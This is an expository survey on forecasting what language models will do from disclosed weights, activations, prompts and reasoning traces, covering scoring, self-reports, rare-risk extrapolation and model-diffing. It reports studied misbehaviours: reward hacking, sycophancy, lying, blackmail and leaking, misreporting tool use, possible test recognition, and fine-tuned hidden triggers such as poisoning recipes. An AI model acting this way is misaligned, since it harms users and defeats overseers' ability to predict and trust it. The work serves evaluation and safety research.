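# Which Disclosed Artifacts of a Language Model Predict Its Future Actions

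## How a language model produces an action, and what it means to forecast one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which are programs in which a model browses the web, writes and runs code, or works with other agents. People outside the company that built a model often want to know in advance what it will do. For example, a hospital might be deciding whether to install an agent, or a regulator whether to permit one.

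A forecaster is an outsider, human or machine, who tries to predict what a target model will do. A developer can give a forecaster six kinds of artifact: the target model's weights, its activations during a run, its system prompt, its sampling settings, the context it worked from and its reasoning trace. Forecasting is closely related to monitoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A forecaster uses much of the same evidence to predict runs that have not happened yet.

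### One token at a time

Models work in tokens, which are pieces of text usually shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes the whole process in equations and gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user's messages, any documents, and everything the model has produced so far.

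The model turns each token of the context into a list of several thousand numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a new list from those the layer below produced for that position and the ones before it. The numbers that govern this computation are called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The lists the layers produce are called activations, and they vary with the input. The model uses the top layer's activations at the last position to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

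Krishnamurthy gives a toy example with the context "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. The model scores "cat" at 2.0, "ball" at 1.0 and "car" at 0.1, and these scores convert to probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%. A sampling rule then draws one token. Whoever runs the model chooses the rule's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. If the draw gives "cat", that token is added to the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

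In this description, sampling is the only random step. Once a token is drawn, the model's next internal state follows deterministically. During generation, a token the model has drawn affects the next one in the same way as a token from the user, so two runs from the same context can diverge at a single word. Krishnamurthy, discussing factual errors, argues that models have no strong tendency to correct an odd early draw, so the deviation carries forward into fluent text. Experiments are needed to measure how often models do recover, but the possibility that they won't makes a long run harder to forecast than a short one.

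### Reasoning traces and agents

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer, generating it token by token in the same loop as the answer. For some problems, the model cannot do the necessary computation without it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that within one pass through the layers, information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers. To compute for longer, the model has to produce a token and take it back in as input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the same limit, noting that a transformer, the standard architecture, does a vast amount of parallel work in one pass but only a little serial work. *Ceiling of a Task* finds that when filler tokens or a restatement of the question replace the chain, accuracy falls to what a single pass can manage, or to chance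 on the most serial tasks. A forecaster who has the trace for a hard serial problem therefore has an intermediate product of the computation, but the model need not put its work in the trace when the problem is easy.

An agent adds a second loop around the first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this second loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness builds a prompt from a system message, definitions of the available tools, instructions, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model outputs a call to a tool named "shell" with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This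 repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message without a tool call.

An action is a sequence of tokens that a program outside the model carries out. Forecasting actions therefore means forecasting text, but part of the context comes from the world. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by what has happened since, until the text grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. Even the person running the harness does not see everything the model works from. In Codex, the reasoning comes back as a readable summary and encrypted content that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt, and the condensed version of a long conversation also includes an encrypted part.

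### Where the six artifacts sit

One complete run of the model from a given context is a rollout. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, fix a model, a sampling configuration and a context, and let a random seed pick out one rollout among the many possible. Adapted to actions, their setup gives

P(y | W, x, S)

which reads: the probability that the model does y, given weights W, context x and sampling rule S. S needs a generous reading. He and Jiralerspong warn that the distributions they learned to forecast are specific to the sampling rule, to the cap on answer length and to the chat template, the formatting that turns a list of messages into one string of tokens. For an agent the formula covers the step from one context to the next action. Over a whole run the outcome also depends on what the tools return, and no artifact of the model fills that in.

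| Artifact | Exists | What it fills in | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | before any run | W | x and S |
| System prompt | before any run | the opening part of x | the rest of x, W and S |
| Sampling settings | before any run | S, or most of it | W and x |
| Context | during or after a run | x, up to the moment of capture | W, S and later tool results |
| Activations | during or after a run | none of the three directly; they are what W computes from one x | W, S and every other x |
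| Reasoning trace | during or after a run | a part of x for every later token | the rest of x, W and S |

The trace is part of y, the thing to forecast, until the model writes it, and then it becomes part of x. The artifacts that exist before any run also have a practical advantage, since a developer can release them once and a forecaster can use them for any number of runs. Contexts, activations and traces describe only the run they came from, so a forecaster has to generalize from that run to others.

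### Determining behavior and helping a forecaster

The weights, context and sampling rule together determine the distribution of the model's outputs. In principle the other artifacts add nothing, because the system prompt is already in the context, the activations can be computed from the weights and context, and a reasoning trace that hasn't been written yet must itself be sampled. A forecaster with all three and enough computing power could run the model a thousand times and count how often each action occurs, but would still know only the distribution. For example, the best forecast of the word after "The dog chased" is "cat", with 66% confidence.

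But information that fully determines a model's behavior can be of little use to a forecaster. Someone who has the weights but cannot run them has everything that determines what the model would do in any context, yet can learn almost nothing from them. Classical information theory is poorly suited to describing this. Its data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information about a quantity of interest, so activations computed from weights and context should add nothing for anyone who has both. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power, and defines usable information in a way that allows computation to create it. Similarly, a very long number determines its prime factors, but a person who needs the factors is much better off being told them. *From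 Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what a computationally bounded observer can learn from data.

How much an artifact helps therefore depends on the forecaster. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a small model on another model's reasoning traces. The small model made better forecasts from the traces than much larger models that only read them.

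Forecasting is useful when running the model takes too much computation or is not possible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether tools for inspecting activations help a forecaster predict how a model would respond to an altered input. It acknowledges that doing well on the test is not useful in itself, because anyone with that much access could run the model on the altered input. Levy and colleagues point out that checking an answer against N reruns multiplies an already long computation by N. Sampling also gives no warning before the sampled behavior occurs, and a rare behavior may take a great many samples to appear. Many outsiders cannot run the model under the developer's conditions.

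### Four things to forecast

A forecaster may want to predict the distribution of what follows one particular context. Levy and colleagues study a version of this they call rerun consistency, which is the probability that a fresh run on a prompt will end in the same answer as a given complete run. They measured it by running the target model ten times on each prompt. Most work that reads a model's internal state instead predicts something about the run in progress, such as whether the answer now forming is correct.

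A forecast is often about a behavior rate, the share of rollouts that show a given behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures behavior this way across nine evaluations. Its test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer under pushback, separately for each exam subject. This rate is an average over contexts, so it depends on which contexts are included. A model that gives in on 30% of exam questions may do so far more or less often with paying customers.

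Another kind of question is how the model would have responded to a changed input, such as whether it would still have approved the loan if the applicant's age were missing. Levy and colleagues delete one segment of a prompt and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. They keep only prompts on which the model gave that answer in at least 70% of the original runs, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the deletion. Researchers also use such questions to grade explanations of a model's behavior. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if a reader can use it to forecast the model's responses to edited inputs.

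The situations nobody has tried are probably the ones that matter most for safety. Blandfort and Pawar observe that evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. The gap is worst for long interactions with tools and several parties, which are expensive to construct and hard to measure faithfully. The forecaster may be unable even to describe the context in advance, and nobody can score the forecast until the situation arises. Studies approximate the problem by holding data back, although a held-out dataset still covers only situations that somebody thought to include. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two datasets and tested them on a third, with and without some further training on it. They acknowledge that this does not establish how the method would cope with substantially different tasks.

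### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 70% of runs. A forecaster who always says "it will refuse" has an accuracy (the share of predictions that are correct) of 70%. A forecaster who says "70% likely to refuse" gives a much better forecast, but gets the same accuracy once a cutoff turns the probability into a yes or a no.

The Brier score separates them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines it as the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0 and a lower score is better. If the true rate is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

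p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Stating 70% gives 0.21, always saying 50% gives 0.25, and declaring refusal certain gives 0.30. No forecast can beat 0.21, because the term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the draw, which no knowledge of the model can remove. The best possible score can therefore be only slightly better than the score from always saying 50%.

AUROC is the chance that a forecaster scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a forecaster who says 2% where the true rate is 40%, and 3% where it is 80%, has ranked the cases correctly but would badly mislead anyone who needed the actual probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* notes that forecasts can discriminate well and be miscalibrated, or the reverse.

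Suppose the 70% is an average over two equally common types of request, one that the model refuses 95% of the time and one that it refuses 45% of the time. A forecaster without the artifact as context can only predict 70% for every request, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.5. If the context lets the forecaster give the right rate for each request, the Brier score falls to about 0.15 and the AUROC rises to about 0.80. This improvement is the uplift. The AUROC is still well below 1, even though the forecaster knows both rates exactly.

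Studies that forecast a set of rates usually report the correlation between forecast and measured values. Blandfort and Pawar use Pearson's, which measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and add the mean absolute error and the signed bias, which shows whether forecasts run too high or too low. Levy and colleagues prefer Spearman's, which compares only rankings. Measured rates are noisy because they come from a limited number of runs, and this noise puts an upper limit, the noise ceiling, on the correlation that even a perfect forecaster can reach. In the example with two sorts of request, the limit is about 0.55 with one run per request and about 0.90 with ten, so a correlation of 0.5 would be close to the limit with one run but mediocre with ten.

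Blandfort and Pawar estimate a ceiling for every pairing of model and evaluation, and discard pairings where the behavior is too noisy or too constant to rank. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examined four common estimators of such ceilings in neuroscience, where researchers compare models with brain recordings, and found that existing methods set the ceiling too low in various settings. If the same happens with language models, forecasters will look closer to perfect than they are.

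How informative uplift is depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Would this change your answer?* gives its baseline forecaster the transcript of a run, meaning its visible inputs and outputs. The other forecasters get the same transcript plus up to five queries to a tool that reads activations, so any difference between them and the baseline reflects the tool. Blandfort and Pawar complain that earlier comparisons between what models say about themselves and what they do lacked a baseline that never consults the target model. Without one, a model's accurate description of its own behavior might reflect only general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

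## What can be forecast with no artifact, from past behavior and from other models

A forecaster with no artifact can use other models' published test results and any record of how the target model or its predecessor has behaved. A forecaster with access to the model can also ask it what it would do. An artifact is useful only to the extent that it improves on forecasts like these.

### Asking the model, or looking at other models

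Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen forecasting methods on their nine behavioral evaluations. They used twelve model entries from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Each evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects, and the methods predict the rate of the behavior in each condition. They tuned the methods on part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored every method once on test data they had set aside. The scores below are correlations.

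When a model was given only a description of the situation, its statement about its own behavior had a correlation of +0.04 with what it did. The correlation was +0.19 when the model had its own measured rates on other conditions, and +0.24 when it had the exact test items. An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) with the measured history reached +0.28. The average measured behavior of the other models had a correlation of +0.53, without any input from the target model.

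| Evaluation | Own statement | With own history | With test items | Analyst with history | Other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | −0.16 | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.31 |
| Misuse of tools under pressure | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.35 | +0.46 |
| Capability (exam accuracy) | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.43 | +0.19 | +0.83 |
| Sycophancy | +0.03 | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
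| Reward hacking (wrong answers that earn points) | +0.02 | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.48 | +0.89 |
| Airline agent: policy violations | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Airline agent: handing over to a human | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction | +0.19 | n/a | +0.18 | n/a | +0.30 |
| Mean | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

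The +0.24 probably doesn't reflect self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the same items and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the target model's behavior just as well (+0.28). Other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better (+0.35). A model's answers also fitted other models' behavior (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). Their explanation is that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

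First-person wording does add a favorable bias. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Every model in the pool answered that it would never misuse tools, under every condition it was asked about. More explicit questions could make this bias worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would reward hack 75% of the time when given a vague description, and 0% when told that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

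Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method that took more work. They had another model write new scenarios from a description of the evaluation, then ran the target model on them. This reached only +0.14. They had predicted that letting the scenario writer see the real test items would help, but it didn't (+0.11). This was one of three of their thirteen advance predictions that failed. The exception was the blackmail evaluation, where scenarios written without seeing the real items gave the best forecasts of any method (+0.56), and seeing the items made the forecasts worse (+0.27). The writer that had seen the items copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. Testing a model on situations that only look like the real ones is therefore a weak substitute for testing it on the real ones.

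### Why the figure of +0.53 misleads

It would be easy to conclude that an artifact must beat +0.53 to be of any use, or that other models tell a forecaster most of what there is to know. The average hides a range from +0.89 on reward hacking to −0.09 on airline policy violations. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation between conditions is specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the target model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. The result is about 0.04 for capability and 0.10 for reward hacking, against 0.97 for airline policy violations. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so the other models' average already contains nearly all the predictable variation, and an artifact has little left to add. But which forbidden requests an airline agent will carry out differs greatly from model to model. The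 average of other models predicts almost nothing there, and information about the particular model could be worth a great deal.

These shares are rough because they depend on which models are in the pool, and because the airline evaluation has only seven test conditions per model, which makes its correlations noisy. The low end of the ordering held up on the test data, but tool misuse, which Blandfort and Pawar had expected to be among the two most model-specific behaviors, came fourth.

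The +0.53 correlation is also an incomplete measure of how well outsiders can forecast. It is calculated across conditions within one model, so it reflects whether a forecaster can identify the conditions where the model will misbehave more, but not how much it will misbehave overall. If a model did everything harmful at exactly twice the average rate of the other models, their average would correlate perfectly with its behavior but miss its overall rate of misbehavior, which a regulator would most want to know. Forecasts from the other models' average had a mean absolute error of 18 percentage points.

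The method also requires measurements of other models in the same conditions, so it cannot be used for situations nobody has tried. The scores leave out cases in which a model never misbehaved. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took no misaligned action in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction conditions, so a forecaster who correctly predicted this would have received no credit. Blandfort and Pawar cannot tell whether such models are that safe or recognized the test.

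### The previous version of the same model

For a new version of an existing model, the simplest forecast is that it will behave like the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about tool use, and used the rate of each in GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast its rate in GPT-5.4's. They compared this forecast with a much more laborious method, in which GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply in real conversations between users and earlier models.

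Replaying conversations gave a closer forecast than the old model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the preregistered measure. Many rates had barely changed between the two versions, which made the old rate hard to improve on. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and replaying was closer in eight of those. Across several releases, it also predicted the direction of changes this large correctly 84% of the time. The old model's rates are therefore a strong baseline for most behaviors, but they can't show which ones are about to get worse.

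Forecasts made by replaying conversations can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product.

A forecaster can also use data from a wider set of related models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicted how easily users could get around a new model's safety training from a few of its answers and the records of previously tested models.

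### Self-reports as a disclosed statement

A developer could also publish a model's own account of how it behaves. This takes little effort, and some studies report more encouraging results for such accounts than Blandfort and Pawar do.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had asked the wrong questions, because personality questionnaires ask about broad traits, which predict particular actions poorly even in people. They instead asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, stated intentions correlated with behavior at +0.40 on average, about what psychologists find in humans. Answers to questions about broad traits predicted essentially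 nothing.

But in this setup the model's statement is still in its context when it acts, and may influence the action. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions to a separate conversation, the relationship collapsed for sycophancy. It remained for implicit bias, where training seems to fix the behavior more firmly, and to some extent for honesty. The relationship can also be negative. Within one conversation, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped answers (−0.59), and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the overall correlation was −0.53. A forecaster would need to have already tested the model to know whether its statement predicts the stated behavior or the opposite.

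Two other studies collected models' statements and behavior in different settings, with different results. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation for individual tasks, then offered them pairs of tasks in separate sessions. The models tended to choose and carry out the task they had rated higher. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models on four personality traits, using scenarios written to match the statements the models had agreed or disagreed with. The models' self-reports often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait.

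These results are compatible if self-reports mainly reflect general knowledge. Different models may rate the same tasks as appealing, in which case one model's ratings would predict another's choices. The self-reports did badly at ranking models against each other, which requires knowledge of how the models differ. The motivation result would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge if a model's own ratings predicted its choices better than another model's ratings did.

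The best evidence that a model's statements can reveal something specific comes from models that researchers altered for this purpose. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-14B that had acquired hidden behaviors through fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). For example, one version switched to French after a trigger word, and another put poisonous ingredients into fish recipes. For each version, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that sustains the activations associated with the hidden behavior while the model answers questions about itself.

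The researchers asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a hit when at least one of the five answers described the behavior. The average hit rate was 66% over seven hidden behaviors and a control, compared with 39% for an earlier adapter trained on many different models. The answers also seem to reflect what the model has learned, not only what is in its training data. With adapters trained at successive stages of the French-switching model's training, the hit rate stayed at or below 8% until the model had largely learned the behavior, then jumped above 50%.

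This is evidence for self-reports, but it differs from an ordinary statement by a model because the method needs the model's weights and fine-tuning data, so any success counts as uplift from those. The method also produces many false alarms, because 29% of all answers described a distinctive behavior other than the one Kutsyk and Zieliński were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know the behavior in advance would have to test each claim. An answer such as "I sometimes give false information" suggests what to test for, but not how often it happens. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own measured rates, but the gains were narrow and the training changed the behavior being predicted.

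### Predicting a decision from other answers

Asking a model about a specific case predicts what it will do much better than asking about its habits. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to decide whether to test patients for kidney disease, work out who was the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predict the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, such as how likely a patient was to have the disease, and the other thirteen asked for a decision.

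Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. They estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. Many of the decisions came with an explicit threshold τ, such as "test the patient if the probability is above 20%". For these the forecast is

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

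where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), α is a general lean toward or against acting, and β is how sharply the model responds to the threshold. If α is zero and a model's answers imply z = 15%, the formula predicts that it will probably test the patient at a threshold of 10% and probably not at 20%.

For the most capable models, this formula ranked held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons and explained 60 to 90% of their variance. It also worked on new kinds of question. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a probability threshold, as a statement of how much worse one kind of error was than the other, and as a bet. They fitted the formula to two of these framings in two domains and tested it on the third framing in a third domain. For the best models, AUROC was still close to 1. Weaker models were much harder to predict, partly because the framing changed their decisions.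 For instance, they were often more reluctant to act when the choice was presented as a bet.

A forecaster does not need many answers. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Answers about the patient are useful even though models' statements about themselves are nearly worthless. A model has to assess the patient to make the decision, so a question about the patient draws on the same computation. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through a model contains its rate of misbehavior across many situations, so the model cannot look it up.

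This result has limits. The forecaster needs the case and must be able to question the model about it, so this is closer to a partial rerun than to a forecast from nothing. Each decision is a single answer, with no tools or long sequence of steps. Smolin and Wilder found that two runs on the same case could produce different beliefs. In the two models they examined, about half the variation in stated probabilities within a case came from differences in the runs' initial reasoning. Their main experiments predict each model from its own answers. Capable models may agree about most patients, in which case another model's answers would predict a model's decisions nearly as well.

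Research on preferences gives similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, used those choices to rank the outcomes, and predicted further choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated from dedicated questions did not reliably account for how models played strategic games. Under ordinary conditions, the models favored their own payoff more than their answers had implied. But their choices in one game were a useful guide to their choices in another. A record of what a model did in a similar situation is therefore usually better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire.

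### Behaviors too rare to have been seen

Past behavior seems to be no help in forecasting a behavior that has never occurred. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would get through 1,000 runs without harm about one time in twenty. At a million runs a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 incidents daily.

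*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same test. A query that has produced only refusals may still have, say, a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Researchers can estimate this chance, called the query's elicitation probability, by sampling many answers or, for a specific output, calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and the paper forecasts how fast it rises.

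They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the one called Gumbel. In that case, if S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

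log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The worst of n queries should be roughly where S equals 1/n, which gives

−log p_max(n) = C · n^(1/a)

where C is a constant, equal to e^(b/a). Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and it should shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

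Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for theirs. On multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, where the system prompt varied between runs, forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the model favor the bad option, which is when a forecast is most needed.

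A factor of 50 is a large error, although it may be tolerable when the alternative is an estimate of zero. The assumption about the tail is more worrying. Ten points determine the line, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach after seeing what fails. A model with a hidden trigger, like those Kutsyk and Zieliński built, could produce a smooth line from queries that never contain the trigger.

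Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the underlying measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the rare output more often, then correct for the alteration. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders who can only send queries still need the full number of samples.

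Angell and colleagues also found that checking one answer per request can miss many of the harmful answers a model might give. When they took Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. After they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. They could use their estimates to forecast average and worst-case risk on requests they had not tested. But ordinary rewording of a request sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who has measured one wording precisely may know very little about another.

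## Weights: running the model and reading it

A forecaster who has a model's weights can run the model on any context and count how often it takes a given action, or read the weights for signs of what it would do on inputs nobody has thought to try. Running the model is the most direct way to forecast its actions, and the main obstacles are cost and the difficulty of reproducing real conditions. Reading the weights could in principle cover inputs that sampling misses, but so far it has worked mainly on small models and on models that researchers altered on purpose.

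### What running the model requires

A forecaster who has the weights can choose the context and sampling settings, and no provider can limit the number of queries or replace the model with a newer version. To measure how often the model behaves in a certain way, the forecaster needs contexts like those in deployment, the settings that will be used there, and enough runs to estimate the rate.

Replaying a particular run exactly is harder. The forecaster needs every token of the context, including tool results, as well as the sampling settings, the random seed and the same numerical setup, since tiny rounding differences between chips or software versions can change which token the model produces. A forecaster who lacks only the seed can still sample from the same distribution, but will usually get a different run. If part of the context is missing, the distribution may be wrong.

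Agents are harder to replay because a recorded tool result is useful only while the model repeats the recorded actions. If the model runs a different command, the forecaster has to recreate whatever the tool was connected to, such as a file system, a website or a customer. Even a developer with full access can get this wrong, as Williams and colleagues did when forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser.

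### What clean runs rule out

Suppose a behavior occurs with probability p in each run. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. For 1,000 clean runs this gives the earlier figure of 0.3%, or 3,000 events in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one event in a million uses, a forecaster needs about three million clean runs. If each run is an agent task that lasts an hour, that comes to around 340 years of machine time.

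*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an output's true probability is far below 1/n, a tester who draws n samples will almost always see zero instances of it, and so cannot tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. At a billion uses a day, the first would mean an incident about every ten days and the second practically never.

The bound also assumes that the test runs resemble the real ones. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Three million clean runs dated 2026 would be no evidence about that model's behavior in 2032. AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests, raises the related worry that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for situations that testers build to tempt it.

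Sampling too few answers can even put models in the wrong order. When Angell and colleagues looked only at each model's most likely answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were tied. With 10,000 samples per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of requests to Llama, 64% to Qwen, 27% to Phi-4 and 18% to Olmo-3-7B.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of such measurements by sampling from an altered copy of the model. To make the copy, they average the activations for a set of unsafe examples, subtract the average for a set of safe ones, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations while it writes. This is called activation steering, and it makes harmful answers much more common. They draw k answers from the steered copy and correct for the steering:

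estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if a judge model rates answer xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q is the same probability for the steered copy. A harmful answer that is 200 times as likely in the steered copy therefore counts as 1/200 of an answer. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

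The method's estimate will miss any kind of harm that the steered copy almost never produces. Angell and colleagues guard against this by blending in some of the original model's probabilities. The method also measures risk one request at a time, so someone still has to think of each request.

### Comparing a model with its base

A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and none is labeled with what it does. Comparing them with the weights of a related model makes them easier to interpret. Many models are fine-tuned from a base model, and a forecaster who has the weights of both can focus on what fine-tuning changed.

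Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base model by running both on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They record each model's activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens, subtract the base model's from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position. An average difference is a list of numbers like any other activation, so they can feed it back into a model. First, they insert it at the end of a short prompt designed to make the model output whatever word the activation represents. Second, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding the average difference to its activations while it answers ordinary questions.

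Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the first method's top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Steering, the second method, produced text like the training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

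They then tested how much this helps an investigator who doesn't know what the fine-tuning was for. They used 33 fine-tuned models built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned a game in which they keep a word secret, and the last was the cat-loving model. The investigator, GPT-5, had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5.

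| Investigator's access | Broad purpose found (grade 2 or more) | Much of the detail found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a large improvement, but Minder and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to realistic models. They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. Every example used to fine-tune these models is about the same subject, so a model can fit the data better by always shifting its activations slightly toward that subject. When they removed the difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three they examined got better at predicting ordinary text.

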